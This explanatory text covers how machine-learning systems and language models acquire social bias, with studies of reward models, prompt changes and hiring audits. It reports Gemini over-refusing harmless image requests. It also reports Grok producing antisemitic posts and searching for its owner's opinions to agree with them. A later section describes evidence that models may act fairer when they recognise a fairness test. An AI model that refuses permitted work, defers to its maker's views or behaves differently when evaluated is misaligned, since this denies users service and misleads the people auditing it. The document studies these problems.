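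A better test was possible in health care, where the artificial patient records included illness as well as cost. Two models learned to predict cost, one with past costs and demographic data and one without them. The second found more of the sickest patients than the first, and it selected more Black patients whatever the size of the programme.

### Job adverts and the price of attention

Unequal results can also come from prices. In 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published a field test of an online advert for careers in science and technology. The advert was meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it. Many advertisers want to reach younger women, so it costs more to show them an advert, and software that buys the cheapest views shows the advert to more men.

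For example, if it cost 5 cents to show an advert for science jobs to a man and 10 cents to show it to a woman, $100 would buy 2,000 views by men or 1,000 by women. Software told only to maximise views would spend all the money on men. Women's views might cost more for reasons unrelated to science jobs, such as a cosmetics company bidding high for their attention. This can happen even if past hiring decisions were fair and the data includes plenty of women.

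Maximising clicks could have a similar effect. In a 2013 study, Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were much more likely to bring up adverts suggesting that the person had an arrest record. Users may have clicked more often on adverts that fitted a stereotype, leading the system to show more of them, though the study doesn't prove this.

### Which problem does most damage?

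*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares three of these problems by deliberately creating them in the training data but not the test data. The researchers used five tables of data about people and communities and two collections of medical images. They used one table twice, which gave eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. No model received the trait as an input, and the researchers ran each experiment ten times.

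They made a group scarce by removing some or all of its members from the training data. They imitated unfair records, which they call label bias, by changing some of the group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, as a prejudiced manager might. They then compared how often the model correctly recognised people in each of the two groups who deserved a favourable outcome. The table shows the gap in percentage points for five of the comparisons. The second column shows how well the other facts reveal the trait, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

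| Data and groups | Trait revealed | Original gap | Group removed | One-fifth of outcomes changed | All outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, married and unmarried | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Reoffending, white and Black | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, white and other | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

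Unfair records did far more damage than scarce ones. Removing the group's records entirely clearly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, while changing all the group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones did so in six. The two exceptions concerned reoffending and employment, where the other facts revealed little about race. If a model can't infer who belongs to the group, unfair records make it harsher towards everyone, not just the group's members. When the researchers removed the most revealing facts one by one, unfair records had a smaller effect.

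When one-fifth of the outcomes were unfair, in six of the eight comparisons leaving the group out of the training data produced a smaller gap than including it. But in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation, so the study does not firmly establish this result.

The finding on scarcity probably doesn't apply everywhere. A model trained on one group will work for another if the same facts predict the same outcomes in both, but a model trained on names from one culture would fail on names from a different one. The study did not test face recognition or language. Its researchers warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce data about a disadvantaged group for testing a model, where it is most useful.

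The study also proposes a measure to detect each problem in a data set. For scarcity, it takes the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. For stand-ins, it trains a second model to guess the trait from the other facts, and calculates the chance that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. In the hiring example at the start of this section, 64 per cent of pairs have the member of the first group in district 1 and the member of the second in district 2, and 32 per cent are ties. Counting a tie as half, the chance is 0.8.

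The separation difference, the measure for unfair records, is the average of two gaps. The first is the difference between the two groups in how well the model ranks successful people above unsuccessful people from the same group. In the hiring example this gap is zero, because the model ranks no better than chance in either group. The second gap comes from comparing people across groups. The model ranks a person hired from the first group above a person rejected from the second 80 per cent of the time, but it ranks a person hired from the second above a person rejected from the first only 20 per cent of the time. This gap is 0.6, so the separation difference is 0.3.

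The measure would also be 0.3 if the managers had been fair and the second group really were less qualified. The researchers accept that the data may not distinguish an unfair record from a real difference. They also don't specify how much bias is too much, and their measure for unfair records hardly responded in the COMPAS data. The measures are useful as warnings, but someone who knows how the records came about still has to interpret them.

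### Is the bias in the data or in the algorithm?

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared an image in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He said the program had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same program would make everyone look African if it were trained on faces from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased data sets.

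LeCun was probably right that different photographs would have produced different faces. But while the data determine which group a program favours, its rule for choosing an answer determines how strongly. If 70 per cent of the training photographs show white people, and a blurred picture could equally well show a white or a Black person, a program that always returns the most likely face will return a white one every time, not 70 per cent of the time. The hiring cutoff similarly turned scores of 0.46 and 0.34 into acceptance for everyone in one district and refusal for everyone in the other.

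The philosopher Catherine Stinson argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that algorithms can contribute to bias independently of the data. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, but hired teachers too slowly for the last classes. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

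Another of Stinson's examples is the British government's method of awarding A-level grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The method adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, nobody there could receive it that year, however good their work. This tended to help pupils at private schools and hurt pupils at state schools in poor areas. Stinson considers the old exam results arguably less biased than teachers' grades, and blames the way the model tied individuals to their schools.

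Stinson also cites a study of k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters around central points. The method can be unfair even when the data are complete and correct. Suppose 1,000 people live at one end of a town, 1,000 live at the other end 10 kilometres away, and 10 live in a village 50 kilometres beyond that. K-means places two clinics to minimise the total of everyone's squared distances, so it puts one at the near end of the town and the other just beyond the far end, and the villagers travel 49.5 kilometres. A version that minimises the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off would put one clinic in the middle of the town and the other in the village, so everyone in the town would travel 5 kilometres. More data would not settle which plan is fairer.

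Part of the dispute is about what "algorithm" means. Žliobaitė says that algorithms do not discriminate, because an algorithm is only the procedure that produces a model, and the model makes the decisions. Stinson uses the word for a set of rules applied to a particular task, so alphabetical order can be harmless at a conference registration desk but unfair for assigning scarce teachers. Both would agree that designers' choices can produce an unfair system.

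The data are still often the right place to look first, since unfair records did so much damage in the 2025 experiments. But designers need a more specific diagnosis than "biased data" to know what to change. Adding more women's résumés would not help if managers had unfairly rejected those women, and new data about applicants would not have changed the price of showing them a job advert.

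## How do language models pick up social bias, and what does later training change?

Designers shape a chatbot in three layers, and different people may be responsible for each. The first is pretraining, which trains the model on text. The second is post-training, which adjusts the model using judgements about which answers are good. The third is the system prompt, written instructions that whoever runs the chatbot places before every conversation.

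| Layer | What the designer chooses | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Which texts to include | Which habits in those texts the model repeats, and when |
| Post-training | Who judges the answers, and which answers they compare | Behaviour that the judges never saw |
| Instructions | The wording | How the wording applies to cases its writer did not think of |

A user who gets a prejudiced answer can't tell which layer it came from.

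### Stereotypes as ordinary regularities

Suppose the training text contains "The nurse said that" 100 times, followed by "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times. In pretraining, the model's penalty for each word is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave that word. Its average penalty here is 0.69 if it gives "she" and "he" 0.5 each, and 0.33 if it gives "she" 0.9 and "he" 0.1, so training moves it towards 0.9 for "she". The same calculation teaches the model that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", and the objective does not distinguish facts and grammar from habits of writing about women.

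A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* gives a well-known example from early word vectors, in which the difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

A standard test measures such links. For each job, it subtracts the average similarity to female words from the average similarity to male words. It then adds up the results for one set of jobs and subtracts the total for another. If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.5 to male words and 0.3 to female words, its result is 0.2. If "nurse" has 0.3 and 0.6, its result is −0.3. With one job in each set, the score is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. It would be zero if each job were equally similar to male and female words.

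A designer can't simply delete these links. *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that language models work only because they record which words tend to occur together.

Language models show group prejudice after pretraining, before anybody has rated their answers. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) examined how 77 models continued openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained favoured their "own" group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

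### What ratings can and cannot reach

In a common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score. The company then trains the language model towards high-scoring answers. The result is roughly:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose that a model, asked about an ethnic group, gives an insulting answer 60 per cent of the time and a polite one 40 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and rewards of 0 for the insulting answer and 3 for the polite one, the polite answer's share rises to 93 per cent. Now suppose the same model, asked to suggest a job for somebody based on how they write, says "cleaner" 60 per cent of the time and "manager" 40 per cent. If the reward model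 gives both answers the same score, the split stays at 60 to 40.

Ratings can remove a prejudice that raters notice and leave another in place. Reward models also score answers to requests that no rater saw, so the ratings may have unplanned effects.

### Polite about the group, harsh about its dialect

The best-known evidence for such a split concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They gave models tweets such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", along with versions in standard English, and never mentioned race. They then compared how likely the models were to complete a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" with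 adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 2,019 matched pairs, then 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect.

Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For speakers of African American English, they were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Since 1933, psychologists have asked Americans to choose adjectives for ethnic groups. The models' adjectives for speakers of the dialect were more negative than any those studies had recorded for African Americans.

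The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1 per cent when they were in standard English. When sentencing defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7 per cent of those who spoke African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who spoke standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text did not support the idea that the models simply mark down all non-standard writing.

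The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compares GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. It rates each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the models were asked openly about African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For African American English, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain.

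Hofmann and colleagues suggest that designers and raters recognise and remove open racism, but that few of them know about prejudice against a dialect. Common collections of ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. This fits the arithmetic above. But the evidence on training is thin because it comes from one pair of models, which may differ in more than their training. The researchers also write at one point that human feedback strengthens the hidden prejudice, but their figures show only that feedback did not reduce it.

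### Passing the test and still forming the association

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with a wider range of groups. GPT-4 did well on three standard tests of bias. One uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two people did something wrong. In 98 per cent of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it did not have enough information.

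The researchers then borrowed from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with groups. Their version gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two names or labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the formula for the score, which for school subjects is:

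score = (share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

In one typical reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them humanities, and "boy" after seven, five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no link and 1 means the strongest possible stereotype. When choosing between "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

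In a second test, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. Across eight models, the word test and the decision test each showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker in the decisions. The models refused to answer about 20 per cent of the decision questions and none of the word lists.

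The word test forces a choice between two labels and offers no neutral answer, so a model may follow the stereotype just because it is the obvious way to sort the list. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and English links black with mourning and dirt for reasons that are not all about race. The bias was smaller when the researchers used names of African origin. The decision test is closer to real use, but it does not measure how often models make such choices about actual job applicants.

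*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training can make hidden bias worse. The study found that models trained to behave well often fail to represent race, much like people who claim not to see colour. If a model treats "black" in a list as only a colour, it may not apply what it learned about not insulting Black people. Hofmann and colleagues found no clear change in hidden bias after such training, but the two studies used different tests, so both may be right.

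Many newer models can work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reduces implicit bias, but only in some cases. The paper also notes a long debate about what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. One view is that it reflects patterns in a person's surroundings more than private prejudice. Simple models of word meaning support this view, because they learn similar associations from ordinary text.

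### Leanings in the reward model

The reward model is likely to pick up unintended bias because it learns from a limited set of human choices and then scores every kind of reply. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, then used a program to translate the requests and answers into African American English. Every reward model became worse at picking the better answer, by 4 percentage points on average, and for 12 of the 17 the drop was too large to put down to chance. One reward model scored a refusal higher when a user asked in mainstream English for their partner's iPhone PIN, but favored a reply that supplied a number when the same request was in African American English.

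All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream versions of the answers higher than the translated ones. That result is less certain, because speakers of the dialect had rated sentences from one of the translation programs only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, 11 of the 17 models gave the dialect the higher average score, although some of the differences were tiny. This second test was also flawed, because the texts were not answers to any request.

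Mire and colleagues suspect that the raters don't represent the people who use chatbots. They could not check, because companies and researchers publish little about who the raters are.

Political leanings appear even when the training material is supposed to be neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. To see whether raters' politics explained this, they trained reward models on nothing but true and false statements, such as facts from science questions. They used four sets of facts and three model sizes, and 11 of the 12 combinations still leaned left.

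Fulay and colleagues checked whether the lean came from political content in the facts themselves. Political items made up about 2 per cent of one set and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the lean remained after they removed these. They also checked whether it came from style, since a model might mark down both false and right-wing statements if both contained more words like "not". If so, a very simple model that looks only at runs of three words should show the same lean, but it did so clearly for only one of the four sets. The lean also varied by topic, and on taxes the right-wing statements scored higher. A language model wrote the statements, so some of the lean may come from how well it argued each side. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open.

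Reward models may also inherit bias from the language models they are built on, since companies usually make them by retraining an existing model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama scored words about achievement and independence higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same ratings, the top answers were forms of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

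The researchers then trained reward models from both starting points with identical ratings and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In further runs, the two models came close together only after about 100,000 rated pairs or more, with similar results from two separate collections of ratings. Even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between either model and one built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen. The original models showed the same difference before any training on ratings.

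A preference for "freedom" over "love" is hardly a social bias, but the experiment shows that a preference can pass from pretraining into the part of the system meant to represent human judgement. A company that replaced all its raters might still find that preference in its chatbot.

### Gemini's false history

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to show white people. Google turned the feature off about three weeks after launching it.

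Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan described the company's intent in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that somebody who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity, but somebody who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

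Google tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that these two faults led the model to "overcompensate" in some cases and to be too conservative in others. It is unclear from the statement whether "tuning" meant further training, added instructions or both.

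This is overcorrection, where a measure against one social bias produces a bias in the other direction or some other result that people find unacceptable. Gemini did both, since its refusals disadvantaged white people and its images of soldiers were historically false. The measure was reasonable for images of football players. It went wrong because it was applied unconditionally, and a test with only general requests would not have revealed the problem.

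### Grok's instructions

A chatbot's instructions, called its system prompt, are the easiest layer to change. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update. In early July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the public instructions for Grok, its chatbot that replies to users on X. PBS reported that xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

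On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). xAI apologised and said it intended Grok to give "helpful and truthful" responses, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to code that ran before the bot and was separate from the language model.

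xAI then removed or changed parts of the instructions to see which lines mattered, a method that engineers call ablation. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the findings on his blog. As Willison (2025) quotes them, xAI found three lines responsible. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to put matching the earlier posts in a thread ahead of its "core values", even when those posts contained hate speech.

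None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Their writer may have had lively replies to lively posts in mind, but the wording also covered replies to extremists. The antisemitic content had to come from the posts in the thread or the text Grok had learned from. xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the language model is therefore true only of what changed that week. xAI had also just added other lines to Grok's public instructions, including one that permitted politically incorrect statements. The Decoder reported that xAI removed this permission from one version of Grok after the episode, so xAI may have thought that line was a risk too.

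Days later, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's statements when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, though not when asked about the best type of mango. No instruction described this leaning, and the system prompt told the model to look for sources representing all sides. By xAI's account, which Willison also quotes, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for its maker's views in order to agree with them. xAI added a line telling it to rely on its own independent analysis.

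### Telling the layers apart

Changing one layer while keeping the other two fixed can show which layer causes a bias, and this is easiest with instructions. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. One question, described by The Decoder, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May instructions, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics", but under the July instructions it answered. The newspaper concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right. Because the reporters supplied the old instructions, the wording is the most likely cause of the differences.

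To test the effect of pretraining, researchers can train different starting models on the same ratings, as Christian and colleagues did, or compare a model before and after post-training. Outsiders can make the second comparison only if the model's maker publishes both versions. Models from different companies differ in design and size as well as in the text they learned from, so a difference between Llama and Gemma does not by itself show that the text caused it.

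The raters' influence is the hardest to test. A clean experiment would have two groups rate the same answers, then train the same model separately on each set of ratings. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models leaned further left after post-training than before it, which suggests that post-training affects a model's political leaning. That work doesn't show whether the raters' own views are responsible. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) lists several other reasons why a model might sound liberal, including the kinds of writing that dominate its training text and deliberate safety training.

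A model may also develop a bias that doesn't come from its training text, ratings or instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can acquire new prejudices while making decisions. Suppose an assistant hires workers from two towns, and workers from both towns do a job well half the time. It tries one worker from each. Half the time, one will succeed and the other will fail. If the assistant then hires only from the successful worker's town, it will never find out that workers from the other town are just as good.

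## Do current language models discriminate when they make decisions?

When researchers change only the name on a job application, most language models released since 2024 either treat Black and White applicants about equally on average or slightly favour Black applicants. Most also slightly favour women. But the effects on individual applicants can be large even when the average is small, and the results can change with the question, the wording of the job advert or the order of the applications.

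### The paired audit

A paired audit submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of a protected trait and compares the decisions. The method is older than AI. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how American fair-housing investigators send out pairs of home buyers with similar backgrounds and needs who differ in a trait such as race, to see whether a real estate agent recommends different areas to them.

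The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, using names common among either White or Black Americans. In their 2004 paper, about 6.5 per cent of applications with Black-sounding names led to a callback, and the rate for White-sounding names was 50 per cent higher. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points in callback rates.

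Field experimenters have to vary the résumés they send and compare averages, because an employer might notice two identical ones. A language model that receives each résumé in a separate request has no record of the other, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names thousands of times.

### How the gap changed direction

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such an audit on 14 models. They took 6,006 real American adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

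OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. Of the other 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is the difference between these counts as a share of all pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and the two counts would typically differ by about √1,396, or 37. The actual difference was 510, nearly 14 times that, so chance can't explain it.

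The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White-sounding names or men, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
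| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |

Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and none clearly favoured White-sounding names. Two more leaned towards Black-sounding names, but with 14 models tested, one or two results that weak could easily be chance. The other four showed no clear gap. The sex test covered 13 models, with 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5 favoured men. Of the other twelve, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

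The same gap in percentage points can matter more or less depending on how many people a model accepts. GPT-3.5 accepted 91 per cent of applicants, so its gap meant rejecting roughly 10 per cent of those with Black-sounding names and 8 per cent of those with White-sounding names. A model that accepts nearly everyone is also of little use for narrowing down applications.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-oss-120b accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 1,382 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name in 1,421. These nearly cancel out, but the name still decided who got the interview in 12 per cent of pairs. The model may have reacted to something other than race in particular names, or the applicants may have been so close to the cutoff that any small change in the text would have changed the decision.

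### Did post-training cause the change?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first moved models from copying old patterns to favouring minorities, and then towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this sequence, with race gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. Gao and colleagues also point out that race and sex gaps tend to go together, which is what we would expect if one kind of training caused both.

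Their design can't prove this because it includes only one model from 2023, and the later models differ from it in size and training text as well as in post-training. Two of Meta's Llama models, released four months apart, had race gaps of −3.01 and −0.16, and the one with the smaller gap was much larger. The link between race and sex gaps also depends on GPT-3.5. Among the other 12 models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.07, which is practically none.

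Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested post-training more directly by comparing ten models before and after it. They asked each model to choose between two worker profiles for a job vacancy, and changed the name and graduation year on one profile to signal race, sex and age. After post-training, the models chose Black and female applicants slightly more often, by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on average.

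Most of the change on race came from two models. Post-training reduced the gap against Black applicants from 7.1 points to 0.2 in Google's Gemma 3, and moved IBM's Granite 4 from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Without these two, the average change was close to zero. Post-training can therefore remove a racial gap, but it had little effect on most of the models.

Its effect on age was more consistent. Eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older applicants, and the average change was 3.6 points. Granite 4, which had lost its racial gap, went from no age gap to a 10-point gap. Gao and colleagues could not have found this, because both applicants in each of their pairs were the same age.

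### Thirty-six comparisons without a clear effect

The form of the question may also affect whether a model looks biased for or against minorities. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White ones. When they ranked several requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White ones.

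In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether language models discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. They planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), three fields and three forms of question.

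At the usual threshold, a test of a model that ignores names will still give a "significant" result about one time in 20, so 36 such tests would produce about 1.8 false alarms on average. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests. None of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant after this correction.

In the ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half the advantage that Lukk found. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The order of applications also affected the rankings. The first application in a group of four gained 0.11 positions, roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex, though the data aren't sufficient to establish that the effect of order is really larger.

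### What a null result rules out

A test that finds no gap may just be too weak to find one. Its detection floor is the smallest true gap that it would find most of the time, usually 80 per cent. You can calculate it from the standard error, which measures how far chance typically pushes the estimate from the truth:

detection floor = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the floor. For hiring ratings, the standard error was 0.023, so the floor was 2.8 times that, or 0.064 points. The table compares the floors that Vohra and Ravikiran report with the gaps that Lukk found.

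| Test | Detection floor | Lukk's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.064 points | 0.090 points |
| Hiring, ranking | 0.251 positions | 0.067 positions |
| Hiring, ranking with extra data | 0.074 positions | 0.067 positions |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 positions | 0.067 positions |
| Triage, ranking | 0.232 positions | 0.067 positions |

The original ranking test in hiring could easily have missed a gap as large as Lukk's, so its null result meant little. The researchers therefore added 3,000 ranking requests, and they disclose that they did so after seeing the first result. The new estimate for Black applicants was almost exactly zero, and the data ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions. This limit is lower than the floor because the floor describes a test's sensitivity before the result is known, while the limit also depends on the estimate. In lending and triage, a ranking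 penalty as large as Lukk's is still possible.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis could find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Their results apply to five models and to the 12 made-up profiles in each field. When they gave the same models Lukk's requests for aid, the estimates were in the same directions Lukk had found, but chance could explain them.

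### Can models tell that it is a test?

Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests also told different stories, which disguised the test, the average gap rose to $121. One explanation is that models discriminate less when they recognise a test of fairness.

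Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave equal ranks to all applications that differed only in race, but also to all that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. An equal rank is correct for equal applications, so it doesn't show that a model is hiding a preference. It also doesn't show how the model would rank applications that differ in quality.

The researchers then showed the models the ranking requests and asked what the requests were for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89 per cent of the rankings in which only race differed as fairness tests, but only 2 per cent of the disguised ones. When given a list of purposes that included a fairness test, they chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised rankings. But they also chose it for 74 per cent of rankings that did not compare race or sex, so the list probably prompted the answer.

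A disguised audit gives a better idea of how models behave in real use, but it is harder to build because every group must receive equally strong applications. Vohra and Ravikiran got this wrong in one check, where the applications with Black names happened to be weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 against 3.39 for those with White names. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants, which shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

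### Why audits disagree

Audits often test different decisions, and the direction of bias can depend on which decision is tested. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions, but pay may not follow the same pattern.

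In lending, a model can approve loans evenly and still treat a non-English name as evidence that money is foreign. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents that process mortgage applications. Its researchers added deposits to bank statements under English or non-English names, then asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. Models flagged the non-English names more often, by an average of 58.3 percentage points. The researchers' own agent reduced the gap to 33.1 points. Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap in loan approvals, but they did not ask about the source of deposits, so a lender that relied on their result could miss this problem.

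The wording of a job advert can also affect how models rate male and female candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. Women averaged 6.72 for adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Men's scores changed less, from 6.85 to 7.11. The effect remained when the researchers removed the job titles and left only the descriptions.

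They also compared adverts that welcomed under-represented groups with adverts for the same jobs that stressed "cultural fit" and polish.

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

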